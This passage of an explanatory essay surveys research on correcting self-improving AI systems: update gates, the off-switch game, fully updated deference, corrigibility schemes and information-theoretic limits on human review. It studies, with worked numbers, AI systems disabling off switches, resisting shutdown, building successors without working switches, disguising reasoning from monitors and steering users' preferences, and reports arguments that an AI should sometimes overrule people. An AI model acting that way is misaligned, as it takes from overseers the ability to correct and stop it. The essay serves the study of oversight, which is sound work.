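TRUST accepted far fewer bad updates than the greedy gate, but its final gain was only about one point higher, because the greedy gate also accepted many more good updates, which offset most of the bad ones. Those good updates would matter less if some of the bad ones were impossible to undo. With one model on the programming benchmark, the greedy gate's runs fell by an average of 8.5 points from an earlier high.

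TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, it allowed up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lower the true score by ten points or more. It also depends on an assumption about how much reusing the same examples inflates scores, and the researchers have no way to determine the right correction from the data.

Learned judges may have more trouble over long series of updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares learned classifiers with verifiers that never pass an unsafe update. It proves that if total risk must stay limited, the number of useful updates a classifier can pass falls far behind the number a verifier can. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, the verifier passed about 35% of the safe updates and no unsafe ones, although its guarantee at that scale was conditional.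 A statistical gate can compensate for stricter limits by collecting more evidence about each candidate, as long as the developers have the resources to do so.

None of these gates contradicts the impossibility theorem, because none of them promises to accept every improvement in the true score.

### Does a human reviewer escape the limit?

Moser and colleagues say that a gate which consults a person isn't a computable procedure, so their theorems don't apply to it. Theorists often model human judgement this way. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for example, models a person as an "oracle", a black box that a program can question but not look inside. The same box can represent search results or sensor readings, so the mathematics isn't specific to people.

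Calling a person an oracle doesn't show that their verdicts can't be computed. Suppose developers had the perfect emulation of a reviewer described in the earlier test case. A gate that consulted the emulation would be an ordinary program, so B could run it and do the opposite. The reviewer would then also be wrong about B, because the reviewer and the emulation always agree.

B may not need an emulation. If B can submit the same question to the reviewer while B is running, and the reviewer answers consistently, B can wait for the answer and do the opposite. A real system with access to enough of a reviewer's past decisions might predict the verdict well enough to exploit it.

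Even if the theorem doesn't apply to a reviewer, that reviewer can still fail to judge updates correctly. For example, it doesn't apply to a reviewer who never gives a verdict, but such a reviewer can't identify improvements. Some programs are also too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so no person could judge every candidate correctly.

If a person improves the gate, it must be because of something more specific than being human. Unpredictability makes it harder to design a candidate that defeats the reviewer, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. A larger budget helps with the six tasks, but a machine that waits 20 seconds detects the loss as well as a person would.

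Independence from the proposing system is more promising. Moser and colleagues note that an adversary can't carry out their construction if the candidates come from a process that has no information about the gate. This condition is demanding because it rules out feedback and any other way of learning what the gate accepts, so a loop that learns from its rejections doesn't meet it.

An independent observer may also be able to prove something that the system can't. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers a system A that judges whether programs always stop. A may answer "don't know", but it is never wrong. The paper then describes a program G that takes as input a program P and a record of A's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the conclusion that P always stops, G runs P on the same input that G received and returns a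 different output from P's. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

If A is never wrong, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has concluded that P will stop. But A can never reach this conclusion about G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that conclusion, and G would have to produce an output different from its own, which is impossible. People who trust A can therefore prove that G always stops, even though A can't conclude this itself.

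Panigrahy and Sharan's claim depends on people trusting A. Their short proof assumes only that A is accurate, so a second machine with this assumption among its axioms could write the same proof. If A does make mistakes, the people and the second machine may both be wrong about G. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew a broader conclusion in favor of human insight from related results in logic. Critics replied that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

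It does matter who the reviewer is when the requirement itself is in doubt. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that every automatic check compares a system with a stated requirement, and that only the people the system is for are entitled to decide whether that requirement is right. In the six-task example, calling one score "true" assumed that a slow correct answer is worth as much as a fast one. Someone who needs every answer within ten seconds would rightly prefer the system after the third update. Even if developers measured both scores perfectly, they would still have to ask the users which one they care about.

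## Whether an AI that has learned human values still needs correction

Developers who ask users which score they care about are correcting the system's objective. If an AI system had already learned what its users value, it could predict their answers, and asking would only slow it down. Human correction would then be a safeguard needed only while the system was still learning. This conclusion is sound if the system has learned the right thing and if people contribute only information.

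### When an objective leaves something out

People can't write down everything they want, so the objectives they give to AI systems are incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a system keeps pursuing such an objective. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force tradeoffs. The system maximizes a proxy that counts only some of these attributes.

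Suppose people want the programming assistant's code to be fast (x) and readable (y). Zero is an ordinary level of each, and limited resources keep x + y from exceeding zero. The true value to people is

value = 10 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

so each extra point of speed or readability is worth less than the one before. The assistant's proxy counts only speed.

| Speed (the proxy) | Readability | True value |
|---|---|---|
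| −2 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | −2 | 5.75 |
| 4 | −4 | −6.1 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,014 |

The code is too slow at first, so the proxy helps. Once speed passes zero, the loss in readability outweighs each further gain in speed. The true value can fall without limit because readability has no minimum. If readability couldn't fall below −2, the true value would never drop below 5.75.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, large enough changes to the world must be either impossible or bad for people. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns like those in the example satisfy the first condition if each attribute adds to value and uses resources independently of the others, and if every extra unit uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

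One remedy is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it rewards whatever they currently care about most. If they check the code after every two-point gain in speed, they can stop the assistant at the best point, where the value is 8. If they check only after an eight-point gain, speed has reached 6 and the value has fallen to −54. The remedy therefore requires people to see what is happening, know what matters most and act before the system has gone too far.

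The system must also not waste resources or block the updates. A wasteful system could sacrifice a lot of readability for a tiny gain in speed, and the developers' only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. They could instead require the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, but they would need a way to protect attributes that nobody had listed.

None of this applies to an assistant that has learned the whole formula, including the value of readability, because it would stop at 8 without help.

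### Why an uncertain AI has a reason to defer

An AI that is still learning what people value has a reason to let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an AI that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The AI can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the AI off, an outcome with a value of zero.

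Suppose the assistant is considering a rewrite of a user's whole program. It estimates a 60% chance that the rewrite is worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If the user always judges correctly, the expected values are

acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better by four points because the user stops the bad rewrites. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than acting on its own, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The AI doesn't need a separate rule requiring it to obey.

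Now suppose the assistant has learned enough to be 99% sure that the rewrite is good, and the user makes the wrong decision 5% of the time:

acting: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8

deferring: 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 10 = 9.4

The user now blocks so many good rewrites that deferring to them does more harm than good. With these payoffs, deferring is better than acting only while the assistant is more likely to be wrong than the user is.

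Whether the assistant does better by acting or deferring depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be. If a bad rewrite were worth −1,000, acting at 99% confidence would have an expected value of −0.1, compared with 8.9 for deferring. Deferring would stay better until the assistant was about 99.95% sure. The assistant therefore needs more confidence before acting becomes the better choice when a decision could end in disaster, but enough confidence still makes it so.

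An AI that is completely certain about what people want has a reason to defer to a person only if that person never errs. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Adults could end up in a similar position. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares people asked about the plans of a vastly more capable AI to a dog, which can give useful feedback about dinner but not about whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

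Developers could keep the AI deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the AI less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Developers could also change how much information the AI and the person each have. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI which observes everything the person observes has no incentive to defer, but it also finds that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can backfire.

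### How learning uses up that reason

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. *Fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of several goals is right and believes that people know. If people try to shut it down, it can infer that it was pursuing the wrong goal, and it may do better by letting them take over. But it may do better still by watching people until it knows the right goal and then pursuing that goal itself.

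The rewrite example shows how this can happen even when the AI starts out very unsure. If the assistant is 60% confident that the rewrite is good, deferring to a user who is wrong 5% of the time is worth 5.5. Suppose the assistant could instead disable its off switch, study the user's past decisions and judge with 99% accuracy whether the rewrite is good. Doing the rewrite only when it judges the rewrite good would be worth 5.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though in their model the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal.

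Developers can't keep the AI open to correction by stopping it from believing that it can learn the right goal. If people's behaviour is no evidence about that goal, neither is their decision to shut the AI down, so the AI has no reason to respect it. If some doubts can never be settled, the AI will average over the remaining possibilities and act as though it had a fixed goal. A capable AI can also foresee that it will stop deferring later, which gives it a reason to avoid being shut down now.

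An AI that stops deferring to people once it has nothing more to learn from them does harm only if it has learned the wrong thing. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI may listen carefully to what people say about colours, but once it knows their favourite, it has nothing more to learn from them, even if they are objecting to the paperclips.

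An AI that has correctly learned a person's preferences can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers its owner's preferences from a series of orders, some of which may be bad. When some are, a robot with a correct model does better by acting on the inferred preferences than by always obeying. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best available action. The worse the owner's orders are, the more disobedience eventually helps.

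The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the owner cares about. In simulations, a robot that lacked some relevant features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot that considered irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that developers should make them err on the side of obedience for now.

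### Confidence that comes from a wrong model

An AI's 99% confidence comes from its model of people, which may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system with a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a large loss as a large gain. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, it takes an action that it values at +54 but is worth −50 to its owner. No other outcome is worth more than 2 to the owner, so the system does more harm than good on average, whatever orders the owner gives.

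An off switch that the system is free to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that it should keep going. If the switch overrides the system's choice, the owner can ask for a safe action worth 1 and shut the system down if it does anything else, which gives an average result of +0.9. But this protection fails if the system finds a way to avoid situations where the switch works. Carey argues for shutdown that depends on one small, verified piece of software rather than on everything the system believes about people.

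Models of people are especially likely to contain errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) analyses methods that infer preferences from behaviour. These methods need an assumption about how people choose, and many plausible mistakes in that assumption can lead to seriously wrong conclusions. More data may not fix this. An AI that wrongly assumes people always do what they think best could watch someone try and fail to quit smoking for years, and become more and more certain that they want to smoke.

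An outside check on the AI's confidence can remain useful after deferring on individual decisions is no longer worthwhile. Suppose the assistant is right only 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. It still calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, but the true values are 6 for acting and 7.5 for deferring.

The developers could have a person judge 100 of these decisions. A person who errs 5% of the time, independently of the assistant, would disagree with it in about 6 cases if its confidence is justified and in about 23 if it is right only 80% of the time. So this check can reveal overconfidence even when the person is less accurate than the assistant is supposed to be.

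Smaller errors are harder to find. Telling 99% from 97% accuracy in this way would take more than a thousand judgements, and the check would fail if the person and the AI made the same mistakes. The AI also can't replace the person with its own simulation of one because, as Conitzer points out, an imperfect simulation relies on a learned model of people, which is part of what developers are trying to get right.

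Milli and colleagues propose a check that the system could run on itself. Their robot obeys ten orders, tests how well its model explains them, and keeps obeying if the model does badly. This improved results when the model lacked relevant features. But Carey warns that a system that can detect only some kinds of error will resist correction of the others.

### Accepting correction without being uncertain

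Deference would be more secure if it didn't depend on how confident the AI was. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. Such a system must let its creators alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair or report broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

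Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about its goal would make an AI accept correction. An AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study the question carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. They also rejected penalties for bad behaviour, because an AI with a reason to deceive its developers would look for deceptions that the penalties didn't cover.

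They studied a simpler problem, an AI with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button and otherwise do its job well, without trying to prevent or cause the press. One approach, called utility indifference, pays the AI a compensation, f, when someone presses the button:

f = expected value of its job if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if someone does

If the job is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0, the compensation is 10. The AI then expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any value to influence the button.

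This solution is flawed because it can give the AI a reason to arrange for the button to be pressed. Suppose the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected value is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The unpressed case is then worth 10, and the compensation makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. Building the device therefore raises the AI's expected value from 5 to 10, although the coin is no more likely to land heads.

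Several later proposals try to avoid such problems. The philosopher Thornley proposes an AI that has no preference between futures of different lengths, so it wouldn't give up anything to make its own future longer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this would work even if the AI had no doubt about its objective. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest making shutdown the AI's only final goal, so that an AI with dangerous abilities would use them to turn itself off. One objection is that it might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down.

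In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that Thornley's approach can reduce performance, and offers a way to convert nearly any goal into one that leads the AI to accept updates. The AI is given the ability to refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to take other steps to prevent them. Its reward for each action is the value it predicts the action would have if it refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. It receives this reward when it chooses the action, before the action takes effect.

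Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a target, but there is a 50% chance of a shutdown request on the way. It can disable such requests by making a detour that costs 1 point. With a bonus of 0.1, its choices are worth the following:

| Choice | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Make the detour and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
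| Go directly and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses to shut down, and if developers forbid refusal, it takes the detour. Under the converted goal, it goes directly to the target and shuts down if asked, even when it has no doubt about the target.

Hudson found the intended behaviour in small simulated worlds. Instructions based on the same idea also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. But the incentive works only if interfering with the update mechanism has at least a small downside for the AI. Hudson also relies on the original goal to ensure that people know enough to request the right update. The method mainly protects the last part of the correction channel, where a report changes the system.

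### Whether successors inherit it

Corrigibility protects a self-improvement loop only if each successor is also corrigible. Utility indifference, which compensates an AI so that it has no preference about whether its off switch is pressed, doesn't ensure this. Suppose an AI expects 9.99 units of utility from its task if it builds a successor with a working off switch, and 10 if it builds one without. If someone presses the switch and the successor keeps running, people lose 1,000 units. The compensation then rises to 1,010, so the AI still values that outcome at 10 and builds the successor without a working switch. Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI won't give up even the smallest amount of utility to keep its successors correctable, however much harm results.

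It is also unclear how much the AI should give up to preserve its off switch. If preserving the switch took priority over everything else, the AI might spend all its resources checking that the switch still worked.

An extension of Hudson's method covers successors. A goal is "recursively corrigible" if an AI with that goal accepts updates and has no incentive to create agents whose goals lack this property. The definition assumes it is known which actions would create such agents. This assumption is hard to satisfy for language models, because a model may influence its successor through thousands of training examples, and nobody can tell from reading them how the successor will respond to correction.

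Some more optimistic researchers propose an AI that does what its overseer currently wants, which for most overseers includes being able to correct it. Such an AI would want its successors to serve the overseer's real preferences, not its own imperfect version of them, so small errors would shrink from one generation to the next. Critics reply that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences won't necessarily make it corrigible. An AI that has learned only to seem helpful could pass that habit on to its successors just as faithfully.

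Potham (2025) proposes making corrigibility the AI's only objective. The AI would aim to empower a chosen person to guide and correct it, so it would have no other goal that could give it a reason to resist. The proposal builds on work by Max Harms. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Harms says there has been essentially no empirical work on the idea.

Developers can test whether a successor shuts down, but shutdown is only part of corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) deliberately leaves out deception and the preservation of safety measures, so an AI that met its standard might still hide the faults that would make people want to stop it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that limited tests of individual agents can't guarantee that people can correct the whole system. Testing its proposal would require agents that create successors, so that researchers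 could see whether a shutdown order reaches the successors too.

### Standards that move and can be moved

People's standards change, so even an AI with an accurate model of people has to keep learning from them. But it could learn by watching what they choose, without letting them overrule it.

The argument for correction is stronger when the AI can change the values it is judged by. Suppose a user wants to learn programming. The assistant can teach them or write every program for them, and if it writes the programs, after a year the user would no longer care about learning.

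| What the assistant does | Rating by the user's present preferences | Rating by the preferences the user would have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches the user | 8 | 8 |
| Writes every program | 5 | 9 |

An assistant that aims for the highest rating at the end of the year will write every program. It will have perfectly predicted and satisfied the user's future preferences, but the user would have rejected the plan at the start. More accurate predictions can't determine whether the user's earlier or later preferences should count. Hudson mentions 2024 work by Carroll and colleagues on this question.

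Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, suggests thinking of an AI that learns values as a series of agents, each using new information to set the values of the next. Each agent may therefore have a reason to influence that information. For example, if an assistant's future goal depends on what users say they want, the assistant can make that goal easier to achieve by encouraging users to want simple things.

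Having an AI preserve a user's present preferences isn't a satisfactory answer, because good teaching changes preferences too. A student who comes to love mathematics may be glad of a change they never asked for. Someone has to distinguish education from manipulation, and they can't do it from the AI's record of satisfied users, because both can leave users satisfied.

Human correction is also less reliable if the assistant has made every user dependent on it, because their approval then partly reflects its influence. Developers would learn more from people who had not used it, or from what users said they wanted before they started. They could also set rules in advance, for example that the assistant must ask before it takes over a task that someone wanted to learn. Such rules would reduce the need for continuous review, but people would have to revise them when the assistant found new ways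 to influence its users.

### Decisions that belong to people

The remaining argument for permanent correction is that people have a right to decide, which would hold even if human values never changed. A perfectly accurate opinion poll couldn't replace an election, because only the vote gives the winner authority to govern.

One reply is that an AI that had learned all human values would also have learned that people value deciding for themselves. An AI that agreed with Weston and Foerster about keeping people involved would include that value in its calculations. If users gain 1 point from deciding on the rewrite themselves, deferring is worth 10.4 at 99% confidence, more than the 9.8 from acting.

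But a value can be outweighed. If the stakes were ten times higher, acting would be worth 98 and deferring 95, including the one point for letting people decide. The AI would then overrule people on the decisions that mattered most to them. But a higher expected value doesn't override a right, such as a patient's right to refuse an operation.

A right to decide doesn't oblige people to make every decision. They can let an AI approve routine updates without reviewing each one, as a board of directors lets managers run a company. But this is delegation only if people can take the power back, so the AI has to keep letting them do so however capable it becomes.

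People could also choose to give up that power permanently. Whether they may make that choice for later generations is a moral question, and better predictions of what those generations will want wouldn't settle it.

People may have the right to correct an AI without being able to do so. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept limits that it could overcome. It might do so because it valued them, or because its design made them impossible to escape, but nobody has shown how to build such a design for systems that capable. It might also conclude that keeping people's trust leads to better government. The paper warns that limited emergency powers held by humans, such as Roman dictatorship, tended to expand when the conditions restraining them weakened.

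### What people would want if they knew more

Both arguments for permanence give weight to what people say now, and current opinion can be a poor standard. An AI built in 1850 that deferred to the majority would have helped keep women from voting in most countries. People may also be badly informed or want things they later regret.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should instead act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had more time to work out their disagreements. Such an AI could ignore a mistaken correction for the sake of the people who gave it. The proposal would also address the problem of influenced preferences, because the AI would serve the preferences people would endorse after careful thought, not the ones easiest to satisfy.

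Nobody knows how to specify this standard. *Fully updated deference* says it doesn't look like developers could write it as a simple function of what an AI observes. The result may also depend on details of the procedure, such as which facts people learn first and whose arguments they hear. Choosing those details is a decision about values, so developers would have to make it before the AI could begin.

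It would also be hard to tell a correct extrapolation from a mistaken one. In 1850, an AI that extrapolated correctly would have told people that their descendants would approve of women voting, but a faulty AI might have told them just as confidently that their descendants would approve of something terrible. If either AI could treat people's objections as ignorance, those objections would no longer show which one was faulty.

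People can test an AI's short extrapolations of their values. If an assistant predicts that users would prefer blunt answers once they understood the effects of flattery, developers can explain those effects to some users and see what they choose. They can't run a test like this on a prediction about what people would value after a century of reflection. The AI could still offer that prediction as advice and give its reasons, leaving people to decide whether to act on it. If the prediction is right, leaving the decision to people will delay an improvement, perhaps by decades.

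## How much correction people can supply

People who keep the power to correct an AI system also need enough time to correct it. If a system writes 40,000 exercises for its successor, a programmer can read a few hundred of them, and the next round adds 40,000 more. How much correction a self-improvement loop needs depends on the kind of errors it makes, how fast they grow and how rare they are.

### Shannon's correction channel

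*A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper with which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory, includes a theorem about an observer who sees both the message sent and the version received, which contains errors. The observer helps the receiver fix the errors by sending extra data over what Shannon called a "correction channel".

Shannon proved that this channel needs a capacity equal to the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the original message. With that much capacity, the observer can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors. With less, this is impossible. If each binary digit has an independent probability p of being wrong, the uncertainty per digit is

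H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, H(p) is 0.081 bits per digit. This is more than 0.01 because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. For a long message of n digits, about 2 to the power n × H(p) originals could plausibly have produced the received message, so the observer needs n × H(p) binary digits to pick out the right one.

Suppose an automatic gate makes a million accept-or-reject decisions, and 2% of them are wrong at random. The binary entropy H(0.02) is about 0.141 bits per decision, so correcting the errors takes about 141,000 bits, or seven bits per error. A reviewer who gives 200 yes-or-no verdicts a day supplies at most 200 bits a day, so the job takes at least about 700 reviewer-days.

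| Share of decisions that are wrong | Bits needed per decision | Reviewer-days per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 57 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 404 |
| 2% | 0.141 | 707 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 2,345 |
| 50% | 1 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A gate that is always wrong needs almost no correction, because anyone who knows this can reverse its decisions. Random errors take a lot of correction because finding one doesn't help locate the next.

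### Correcting a rule instead of its cases

Most software errors have a pattern. If all 20,000 wrong decisions happened because the gate accepts solutions that round 2.5 down, a reviewer can explain this in a 100-character sentence. That is 800 bits in ordinary text encoding, compared with 141,000 for the random errors. The developers can then repair the gate, which also prevents the same error in later rounds. Reviewers can therefore correct many more errors in the same time if they look for the cause and correct the evaluator.

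A short description is useful only if the gate can apply it. "Reject solutions that would confuse a beginner" is even shorter, but the developers would still need a way to detect confusing solutions.

Shannon's observer also has a large advantage over a real reviewer, because the observer already knows the original message. The observer could divide the million decisions into batches of 34 and report whether each batch contains an error. The answer is "yes" about half the time, so each answer conveys almost one bit. A reviewer who doesn't know the right decisions would have to check all 34 to give the same answer.

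Reviewing every decision would take a million verdicts, or 5,000 reviewer-days. Each verdict would convey only 0.141 bits on average, because 98% of the time the reviewer would just confirm the gate's decision. The 700-day figure therefore covers only reporting the errors, but most of a reviewer's work is finding them. Reviewers who make mistakes supply even less correction.

### Errors that grow from one round to the next

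In a self-improvement loop, an error in one version can cause a larger one in the next. If A slightly overrates long explanations, B learns from explanations that are slightly too long, and may go on to overrate length more than A did. Control theorists study such errors with the equation

Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ

Here X is the error, a is the factor by which it grows each round, Z is a new random disturbance and U is the correction. Each round, whoever makes the correction learns about the error only through one of M possible messages. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that the smallest M that keeps the error under control is a, rounded down to a whole number, plus one. An error that doubles each round therefore needs three possible messages, or about 1.6 bits per round. Such results are called data-rate theorems.

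One yes-or-no answer per round isn't enough to control an error that doubles each round. Suppose the developers know that the assistant's explanations are at most eight words too long or too short, a range of 16 words. Asking a reviewer whether they are too long cuts the range to eight words. The error then doubles by the next round, which brings the range back to 16 words, and any new disturbances make it grow from round to round. If the reviewer can instead answer "much too long", "much too short" or "about right", the range shrinks to a third before it doubles, which leaves room for new disturbances.

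When several errors grow independently, their growth factors multiply. Three errors that each double give a combined factor of eight, so M must be at least nine. That takes about 3.2 bits per round, or slightly more than one bit per error. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* extends the idea to unreliable channels and finds that every growing error needs its own reliable stream of messages.

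This theorem isn't a serious obstacle for a system with three growing faults, because such a system needs only a few bits of correction per round. With 10,000 growing faults, people would have to supply more than 10,000 bits per round, or more than 50 reviewer-days of work, for as long as the faults kept growing. Errors that shrink by themselves don't add to this total, because they need no correction.

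No one knows how many of the errors in real self-improvement loops grow, or how fast. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in its current models could compound as models build their successors, but gives no growth rate. The theorem also assumes that whoever sends the messages sees the exact error, but reviewers rarely do.

Kostina and colleagues describe a method for controlling an error that grows by less than a factor of two each round, using one bit at a time. Most bits show whether the error is positive or negative, but an occasional bit shows whether it is still within its expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the error again. Human reviewers could similarly check from time to time whether a fault is far worse than assumed. They could also skip some rounds. If an error grows by 50% each round, one bit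 in three out of every five rounds is enough.

### When the rounds get faster

A constant delay doesn't change the minimum number of messages, but the error grows while the correction is on its way. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) gives an exact formula for the smallest worst-case error that any controller can guarantee in a similar model. If each new disturbance is at most 1, corrections arrive T rounds late and each carries R bits, the worst error is

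1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹ + aᵀ/(2ᴿ − a)

as long as T is at least 1 and 2ᴿ is greater than a. The last term comes from the limited precision of the corrections. The other terms are the damage that builds up before a correction can take effect.

The table applies the formula to an error that doubles every round, assuming that people need three days to notice and report a problem and can supply six bits of correction in that time.

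| Rounds in three days | Delay in rounds | Bits per round | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | No limit |

The reviewers work at a constant speed, so when rounds get faster, their corrections arrive after more rounds and contain less detail. More detailed feedback can partly compensate for the delay. *Interplay Between Transmission Delay, Average Data Rate, and Performance* (Barforooshan, Østergaard and Derpich, 2017) shows that a longer delay raises the data rate needed for a given level of control. But with a delay of three rounds, even unlimited detail couldn't bring the worst error below 7, because that much error builds up before the correction arrives.

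The calculation assumes that the error grows as much in a fast round as in a slow one. If developers split one large update into six small ones, each might add only a sixth of the growth, and the extra rounds would do no harm. More frequent rounds are dangerous when each update stays as large as before.

### What a clean audit shows

People can also check a random sample instead of every output. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent samples contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 samples is 4.9%. Reviewers who find none in 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, when n samples contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

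How well people can measure common errors from a sample hardly depends on how much the system produces. A sample of 300 exercises is as informative about 40 million as about 40,000, and one reviewer can check it in a day and a half at 200 per day. People can therefore keep track of common errors even if AI output grows enormously.

Rare errors are much harder to rule out. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 samples without finding a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000, which would take 1,500 reviewer-days. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that even an automatic test would need about three billion runs without a failure to rule out a rate of one in a billion.

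Many safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight public sets of prompts that researchers use to provoke harmful answers. Ruling out a rate of one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set has 2,100. A model that fails at that rate has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT.

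A clean sample also means little if the reviewers didn't look carefully. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, advises readers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before relying on a report that there were none. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, a clean sample of 300 puts an upper bound of about 2% on the true error rate, twice what it would be if they noticed every error.

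Machine checks can reduce the number of samples people need to check. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* proposes proving that a program works in most cases and sampling only from the rest. Suppose a proof covers 99% of the cases that A's code will meet. To keep the overall failure rate below one in 100,000, people only have to show that the rate in the remaining 1% is below one in 1,000. That takes about 3,000 samples with no failures, instead of 300,000.

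Small losses can also add up over many rounds. Suppose each update makes the assistant fail at 0.5% of the tasks it could do before. After 50 updates, it has lost

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%

of its original abilities. An audit of 300 such tasks would find one or two failures per update, which reviewers might reasonably accept each time.

The total loss is easy to find if the developers also compare the latest version with the first. A sample of 12 tasks that the first version could do has a 95% chance of including at least one that the latest version can't. The comparison works only for abilities that somebody tests. For example, if each update makes the code 0.5% harder to read and nobody checks readability, the loss can continue unnoticed.

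### How much one piece of feedback can convey

An audit can show how often people object to a system's output, but an objection may reveal little about what they want. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models feedback as information that passes through two stages. A person forms a judgement based on what they want in a particular case, then expresses that judgement as feedback. For example, a user who wants an explanation for a nervous beginner might find the assistant's answer too abrupt and click thumbs-down. The click conveys much less than the user's judgement, which may not capture everything the user wanted.

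Neither stage can add information about what the person wants, so the feedback can convey only as much as the narrower stage lets through. Cao calls this limit the capacity, C, and expects that the narrower stage is often forming the judgement.

Suppose the person might want any of M equally likely things, each of which calls for a different response, and the context gives no hint. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

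chance of a wrong response ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

with C in bits. If there are 1,024 possibilities and the feedback conveys three bits, the system will be wrong at least 60% of the time. Getting the error rate down to 10% would require at least eight bits. With a million possibilities, it would require about 17. Cao's general version covers mistakes of different sizes, as long as every wrong guess about what the person wants costs at least some fixed amount.

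This formula doesn't include the number of training examples, and Cao concludes that collecting more labels can't by itself bring the error below the limit. That depends heavily on the model's assumption that the person wants something new in each case and that the system gets only one piece of feedback per case. If someone with a stable preference answers ten different questions about it, the answers could convey up to 30 bits, and the limit would disappear. The result is therefore more relevant to one-off decisions, such as whether an unusual research project is worthwhile, than to lasting preferences that people can describe many times.

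Cao also derives an upper limit on the error:

true error ≤ training error + √((K + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

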